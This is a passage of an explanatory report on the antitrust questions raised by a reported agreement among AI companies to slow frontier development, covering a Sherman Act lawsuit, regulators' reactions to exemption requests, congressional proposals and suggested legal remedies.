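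Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself. They also do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and uses no internal documents. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. If courts accept that argument, companies will have a reason not to ask for permission openly.

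Officials have reacted coolly to the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave his personal opinion that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek one while also lobbying for new regulation, which could keep out competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The following month the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Another senior US official was more open and said enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

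Some in Congress have been more sympathetic. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators tried earlier in 2026 to put a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies into the annual defense bill. Critics outside government share Ferguson's suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

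The antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) most often preferred official guidance to an exemption. Several suggested that the agencies review a proposed arrangement in advance and say whether they would challenge it. One warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

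The Justice Department and the FTC may issue new guidance on how competitors can lawfully collaborate. They opened an inquiry into the subject in February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges* explains that the agencies had earlier withdrawn guidance many industries relied on, which left companies less certain about what the law allows.

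Guidance from federal agencies would not bind state attorneys general or stop private lawsuits. Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop when a model reached a specified level of danger, companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with competitors.
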